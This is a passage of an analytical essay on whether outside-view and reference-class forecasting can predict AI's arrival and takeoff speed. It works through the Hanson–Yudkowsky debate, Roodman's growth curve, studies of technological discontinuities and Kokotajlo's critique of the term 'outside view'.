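Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson at length in 2008, objected to the assumption that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) contains his fullest statement of the objection, which borrows from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, at a time when the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. To cut unemployment, the bank then stopped restraining inflation. Employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that a forecaster needs to model the causes of a pattern, because a change in the causes can break the pattern.

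Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, the tendency of computing power to double about every 18 months. Human engineers produced that trend with brains that ran at the same speed throughout. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the latest chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9, the third 4.5, and so on, and computing speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe this as a forecast, and he allowed that faster researchers would also need faster tools, but he thought it showed the direction of the change. A mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if such minds still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

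Hanson's growth modes are open to the same objection. Farmers and factory owners had essentially the same brains as the hunters before them, so neither of the last two transitions shows what happens when the thinkers themselves improve. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's forecast, in which the economy doubles every few weeks, was too slow. Hanson had modelled an economy with many more minds of human quality, but Yudkowsky expected faster and better-designed minds to matter more.

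Hanson answered that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar topics with plenty of data before applying them to the distant future. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. After reading a draft of Yudkowsky's paper, he added that leaving a factor out of a formal model doesn't mean the modeler considers it negligible.

Yudkowsky's argument that progress would speed up is convincing, provided that AI replaces the researchers rather than only helping them. Chip designers have relied on computers for decades, and the doublings have not come faster and faster. But he admitted that he could not quantify the speed-up, so his argument can weaken the case for Hanson's figure of two weeks but doesn't provide another.

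### Whether the data can support such forecasts

David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single smooth curve to the record instead of a series of modes. In its simplest form, his model is:

growth rate = s × (world product)^B

The growth rate is constant if B is zero and rises as the economy gets larger if B is above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data going back to 10,000 BC, is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Each doubling then takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, and output would reach infinity in a finite time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

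Roodman added random shocks, such as epidemics that delay an invention, and still found an explosion all but certain, with a median date of 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could either speed up enormously or collapse, though he did not expect infinite output.

Kahneman's team got a more sobering forecast from the outside view than from the inside view. Roodman's outside view, by contrast, gives a wilder forecast than the inside view, which is based on slowing population growth and steady productivity and puts economic growth at 2.5% a year or less.

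Roodman's curve has a weakness similar to that of Hanson's preferred model. Growth was faster than the curve predicted during the industrial revolution and has been slower since about 1960. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median predicted date of the explosion was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data pushed that date back sixteen years, to 2047.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubted that the early figures could support any such curve. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examined the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy ever since farming began. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel found that a one-off change explained this at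 least as well as a long-running acceleration. DeLong used the same population estimates as Kremer, so Hanson's farming mode depends on them too.

Roodman had tested whether errors in the early data mattered. Shifting the figures down or up by their estimated uncertainty moved the median date only between 2050 and 2043. But this test shifts all the figures in the same direction, so it would not show whether the ups and downs in the series are mostly guesswork. On the other hand, Garfinkel mainly tested whether growth rises in full proportion to output (a B of 1). Evidence against that doesn't rule out Roodman's 0.55, which also leads to an explosion.

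Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Garfinkel that bad data should leave people more uncertain and closer to what they believed before. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to use, but still thought continuous acceleration was more plausible than a few separate modes, partly because a model with more adjustable settings should fit better anyway.

More recent data are much better, and they show no acceleration. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, rises by steady amounts rather than steady percentages across many countries and periods. Its percentage growth rate therefore falls over time. Davidson, in a separate report for Open Philanthropy on explosive growth, argued that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another speed-up,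 since growth has sped up before. Both can be right, because the modern record shows no sign of a coming explosion but includes no period in which machines could do most human work.

### How often technologies jump ahead of trend

AI could also improve abruptly even if the whole economy doesn't, and other technologies provide a reference class for that. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year, then rises from 600 to 800 in five years. That rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years.

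The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were at least a hundred. Many came from trends too irregular to extrapolate. Only ten events produced a jump of a century or more that clearly broke an established trend, and 12 of the 38 trends contained such a jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any year, or 1% in a decade. These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump.

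Nuclear weapons were the most dramatic case of sudden progress. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. By contrast, the ratings of the best chess programs rose between 1984 and 2018 without any jump equal to ten years of earlier progress.

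Some jumps had gradual causes. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes improved steadily for years while ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic. Once planes could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop, the record speed about quadrupled at once. AI could similarly improve steadily and still take over a job suddenly, when it becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised. A jump also need not change the world. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, never filled its holds and lost money for years.

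### Electricity and the speed of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy. Such technologies spread slowly because people have to reorganize their work around them. Electric motors did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned their factories around production lines, nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly.

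Hanson held that most great inventions, including computers, leave the growth rate of their era unchanged. If so, electricity belongs to the industrial mode and can't show how a new mode begins. Yudkowsky's objection also applies. Human owners and engineers took forty years to work out what to do with electric motors, and an AI that could redesign the factory itself might need less time, though it would still have to wait for construction, permits and customers. The comparison with electricity is therefore stronger for AI that people use as a tool than for AI that can do a whole job unaided.

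Growth in 2026 isn't yet enough to tell which of these views is right. No large economy is close to doubling within a year, but neither view implies that one should be by now. Hanson simulated a transition that starts in 2041, and in its first year the growth rate is only 6% higher than before, as if an economy that had been growing by 4.7% grew by 5%. That difference would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Within six years, output in the simulation has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson expected the economy to be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, so a transition like his would soon be unmistakable. Confirming Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would take decades.

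## The objection that no reference class fits

Comparing AI with the atomic bomb, the start of farming or the electric motor assumes that AI is similar enough to one of them. Yudkowsky has disputed this since at least October 2005, when he and Hanson argued about it on a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005), Hanson posted a summary of Kahneman and Lovallo's work and asked whether it meant that people overestimate technical change, perhaps because they imagine how an innovation will come about when they should look up how long similar innovations took.

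Yudkowsky (2005), in a reply with the same title, argued that nothing in the past was similar enough to AI. He wrote that an outside view needs data close to "independent and identically distributed", which means repeated draws from one unchanging source, such as rolls of the same die. Kahneman's team had an obvious reference class in other attempts to develop high-school curricula, and Yudkowsky thought the method worked for that reason. He argued that AI had no such class, so there was no outside view of when it would arrive.

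Hanson had suggested that even this case fits a class, that of events whose predictors said nothing like them had ever happened. One could count how many of those events occurred and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson already had a good idea of what such a count would show, and asked why he didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had compiled a list, so whoever did would have to decide which predictions counted, and would tend to remember the failures or successes that supported their point.

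He argues that the outside view has proved reliable where past cases are plentiful and resemble the new case as closely as they resemble one another, and that AI has no such cases. He adds that where no reference class is obvious, people tend to choose one that gives the answer they already had in mind. He declined to say what makes a class obvious because he thought a list of criteria would only give people more to argue about. This is a weakness, since his argument depends heavily on the word "obvious".

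### Plato, the candle and the late student

*The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presents the argument as a dialogue. Plato observes that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking. He infers by analogy that the living must come from the dead, so our souls survive in Hades. When his opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that death and sleep are different, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, like a software manager who insists that his project is special. Phaecrinon asks why life isn't like a candle, which burns out and does not light again the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with cyclical processes, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

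Phaecrinon accepts the outside view for tasks that people have done many times and usually underestimate. He prefers the inside view for engineering. Engineers had no earlier Moon landings to learn from, but they understood the parts of a spacecraft well enough to calculate which design would get there. For processes that are new and poorly understood, he thinks both views may be useless.

AI fits that last description better than it fits engineering. Developers know much less about why a large neural network behaves as it does than the Apollo engineers knew about their rockets, so the Moon landing doesn't justify a confident inside view of AI. Yudkowsky also gives Plato a final reply that Phaecrinon never answers. Plato says that two people who argue about causes may only be agreeing on folly, and that either of two conflicting outside views might still be more reliable than the best inside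 view.

In 2010 Yudkowsky described a student who had planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. She now planned to finish the next one 8 days early. Yudkowsky thought a forecaster should use her record to predict that she would finish one day early and stop there, giving little attention to her reasons why this time would be different. He thought Hanson was claiming the same authority for a forecast based on a handful of economic transitions, because Hanson had warned his readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next one as an exception. Hanson called this unfair, because he had spent years debating the details of AI with Yudkowsky and had never said that one projection settled the matter.

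### Three classes and three answers

By then a contributor to an online forum had taken a third side in the dispute. The contributor grouped belief in a coming AI revolution with other beliefs in a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky answered by proposing another reference class, to show how easy it is to find one.

| Reference class | Past cases | Implication for AI |
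|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a new world | Religious and other prophecies | Nothing much will happen |
| Speed-ups of the whole economy | Farming, industry | The economy will double every week or two |
| Changes in what does the designing | The origin of life, human design after evolution | Forecasts that resemble the past will look absurdly cautious |

Yudkowsky called this *reference class tennis*, in which each side answers the other's class with one that favours its own conclusion. He did not rely on the class in the last row either. He pointed out that whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled one of the three classes, but by then they won't need a forecast.

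But the classes are not equally good. The 0% figure depends on leaving out people who correctly expected steam power and factories to transform society. Even a hundred failures without a success would not justify a forecast of zero, since Laplace's rule would give the next prediction a 1 in 102 chance of being right. Hanson's class has dates and growth rates, though very few cases. Yudkowsky's own class has two cases, neither with a number that anyone could apply to AI.

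### How similar the past cases must be

Later in the 2005 exchange, Hanson disputed the demand for near-identical cases, which Kahneman and Lovallo had not made. They had warned that people treat important decisions as unique "even when information that could support an outside view is available", and that ignoring the special features of a problem can feel irresponsible. Hanson added that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

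The warning is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls their own problem unique. But it concerns people who ignore existing information, as Fox did, and doesn't show that such information exists for AI. Hanson also cited research in which simple formulas predict better than experts. This research supports his argument less than it seems to, because researchers could learn that the formulas were better only by checking them against many known results.

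"Delusions of Success" goes further, saying that the outside view helps most with ventures a company has never attempted, such as building a plant that uses a new manufacturing technology or entering a new market. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 recommendation of the method for "non-routine projects". But the ventures in these examples are usually new only to the planner, so a city building its first tram, for instance, can look at other cities' trams.

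Something new to the world can still have a useful reference class. The pioneering chemical plants that RAND studied used technology nobody had tried at full scale, and they overran badly as a group. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* goes further, claiming that one can find a reference class even for ground-breaking innovations. Its example is EMI, the Beatles' record company, which developed the CT scanner in the 1970s. EMI had little experience in medicine but tried to build up its own sales and distribution. It took about five years to release a scanner, competitors with established sales networks overtook it, and it eventually left the market at a loss. EMI's managers might have foreseen the difficulty of selling the machine by looking at other firms' attempts to enter the medical business. Those attempts would have been much less useful to Godfrey Hounsfield, its inventor, in judging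 whether it would work.

Yudkowsky later proposed a test. If the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and shouldn't call it an outside view. This test is more useful than "obvious", but a class that is mixed enough will pass it. Farming and industry are so different that AI may differ from either no more than they differ from each other. A mixed class should produce a wide range of forecasts, and two or three cases are too few to show how wide. This is another reason to doubt Hanson's precise figure of two weeks.

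### Could Kahneman's team have pleaded novelty?

Kahneman's team could have similarly objected that the record of the new maths did not apply to them. High schools did not usually teach judgement and decision making, the research was only a few years old, and one of the people who had done it was on the team.

The wording of Kahneman's question to Fox answers this objection. Hayward (2013), in *major projects*, reprints the 1993 account, in which Kahneman asked about teams that had tried to develop a curriculum "where none existed before". Those teams were also doing something new, so novelty was part of the reference class and couldn't be a reason to exclude Kahneman's team from it.

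The subject of the course also had little to do with the delays. Illness, divorce and slow officials can delay a textbook on probability as easily as one on algebra. A new feature justifies rejecting a reference class only if it changes what determined the results of the earlier cases. For example, a team that already had a finished foreign textbook to translate could reasonably have expected to finish in less than seven years.

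By this standard, the case for treating AI as an exception is stronger for takeoff than for the date of arrival. AI that does the work of researchers would change the speed of research, which is Yudkowsky's main objection to using farming and industry as guides. But people did nearly all of the research in the first decades of AI. Like researchers in other fields, they had to win grants and abandon wrong ideas, and they missed optimistic schedules. The case becomes stronger for arrival dates too as AI does more of the research that leads to AGI.

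### Dividing the question

Some questions within an AI forecast do have good reference classes. One commenter on *The Outside View's Domain* distinguished the question of how powerful AI can become from the question of how much progress one small team will make towards it. He thought the outside view suited the second question, and that the answer was "very little". In a later forum debate, a participant argued that AGI is a research project, and large research projects tend to run late. Someone replied that this was a fair reason to doubt a particular project or timetable, but not to doubt that AGI was possible.

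That reply seems right, and accepting it means giving up part of what Yudkowsky claimed in 2005. If a company announces that it will build AGI in three years with a new data centre, a forecaster can use records of how late large building projects run and how often companies miss announced dates for new products. Those records don't show whether the company's method will produce AGI once the data centre is running, which is usually the largest uncertainty. Adding six months for construction delays is sensible, but it doesn't make the whole forecast a reference-class forecast.

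### Choosing a class

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among classes the *reference class problem*. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn gave the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, whose estimated chance of reaching sixty-one depends on whether he is classed with Englishmen of fifty or with people who have tuberculosis. Alan Hájek, who later reviewed Davidson's report, argued in 2007 that the problem affects every major account of probability, not only those that define it by frequencies. Forecasts about railways and curricula face it too, so the existence of several possible classes can't alone rule out an outside view of AI.

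Forecasters can do much less about this problem for AI than for insurance or construction. An insurer with thousands of records can check whether age or illness better predicts death, and can look at people of the same age with the same illness. Flyvbjerg can check whether tunnels overrun more than roads. Nobody can check whether atomic bombs or mathematical conjectures better predict the arrival of AGI, because there are no past arrivals to compare them with, and a class narrowed to machines that match people at most mental work would be empty.

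Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence that people can choose reference classes well without a rule. The best forecasters in the tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock used reference classes successfully, even though almost any political question has several plausible ones. But those forecasters could draw on long records of elections, wars and coups, and they soon learned whether their forecasts were right. Forecasters with similar track records underestimated AI's progress in the 2022 tournament.

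Hanson's main answer was that the inside view leaves forecasters just as free to reach the conclusion they want. In *Parsing The Parable* (Hanson, 2008), his reply to the dialogue, he agreed that outside views become less useful when uncertainty is greater, but argued that inside views do too. Somebody who models AI's development has to pick a few factors and a range of values for each. He saw no general reason to expect the inside view to do better under greater uncertainty. He also said that the two views are typically roughly comparable in value, a milder position than he had taken in 2005.

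Yudkowsky preferred causes because people can argue about them productively and eventually test them, whereas no observation will settle whether life is more like sleep or a candle. This is an advantage when the parts of a model make predictions that can be tested soon, but it did not bring him and Hanson to agreement in their 2008 debate. Hanson is right that the freedom to choose a class is no argument for the inside view, though it is a reason not to give a loosely chosen class the authority of Kahneman's experiments.

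Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed a compromise in 2013 in which forecasters would use several reference classes, weight each by its relevance, and then adjust the result for what they know about the case. He also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others. Davidson's report later used much the same method.

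Combining classes prevents one bad choice of class from determining the forecast, but the result still depends on the weights. Suppose one class implies a 1% chance of AGI within ten years and another implies 30%. Equal weights produce a forecast of 15.5%, while giving the first class 90% of the weight produces 3.9%. People who disagreed about the classes will probably disagree about the weights instead, but they can see how much their disagreement changes the forecast.

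Muehlhauser's example of a successful inside view was the speed of computer processors. Chips performed each step faster and faster for decades, until the trend stopped in about 2004 for physical reasons that engineers understood. A researcher working for him later checked the industry's technical forecasts and found mixed results. Engineers had identified the likely date and the main causes, such as current leaking through very small transistors, well in advance. But the official projections of processor speed followed the old trend and stayed far too high until the 2007 edition. The industry described these figures as targets, which may explain some of the error.

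### What people mean by "outside view"

Some of the disagreement comes from the term itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, once urged people to use the outside view much more, but by June 2021 he wanted them to stop using the phrase. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists things he had heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounded weird. One model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of the term's uses involved a reference class.

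He complained that these other habits got undeserved credit from the good reputation of reference-class forecasting. When someone said that AGI was unlikely "on the outside view", he would ask what they meant. Some had a reference class and a dataset, and he named Davidson's four classes as an example. Others just found the idea too much like science fiction. He did not object to any of the methods, and even thought that suspicion of weird ideas had its uses, but he wanted people to say which one they were using.

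In a later review on the same page, one reader replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes to retire those words. The reviewer found the distinction helpful and thought Kokotajlo should have advised people only to ask what a speaker means. Kokotajlo called that version very sensible but stood by his own. A second reviewer used "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either was better, but agreed that calling Hanson's growth forecast an outside view overstated its strength.

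Yudkowsky predicted that a ban would achieve little, because people would call the same arguments "reference class forecasting" instead. Kokotajlo thought even that would help, since the phrase prompts listeners to ask which class the speaker chose and why. The reviewer's milder advice would have the same benefit if people followed it. It matters most that people cite the experiments only for the method that researchers tested. Buehler's results with students support using one's own record of late essays, but they don't support dismissing an idea because it sounds strange.

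### Neither early nor late

If Yudkowsky is right that no class fits, forecasters lose one reason to expect AI late, but they don't gain a reason to expect it soon. Anyone who accepts the objection has to give up the optimistic classes along with the pessimistic ones. In his 2005 message, Yudkowsky said that anyone who put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed".

He did not hold to that entirely. When someone asked in 2010 what he meant by saying that AI would "eventually" improve itself rapidly, he described a probability distribution that peaked 20 to 40 years ahead, between 2030 and 2050, and had a long tail. He still preferred what he called the *weak inside view*, which uses causes to predict roughly what will happen but not when. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares are confident about what superhuman AI would do to humanity but decline to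 name a year, which makes their prediction very hard to prove wrong.

Kokotajlo is more willing to give dates. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. His median estimate was somewhat later, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.
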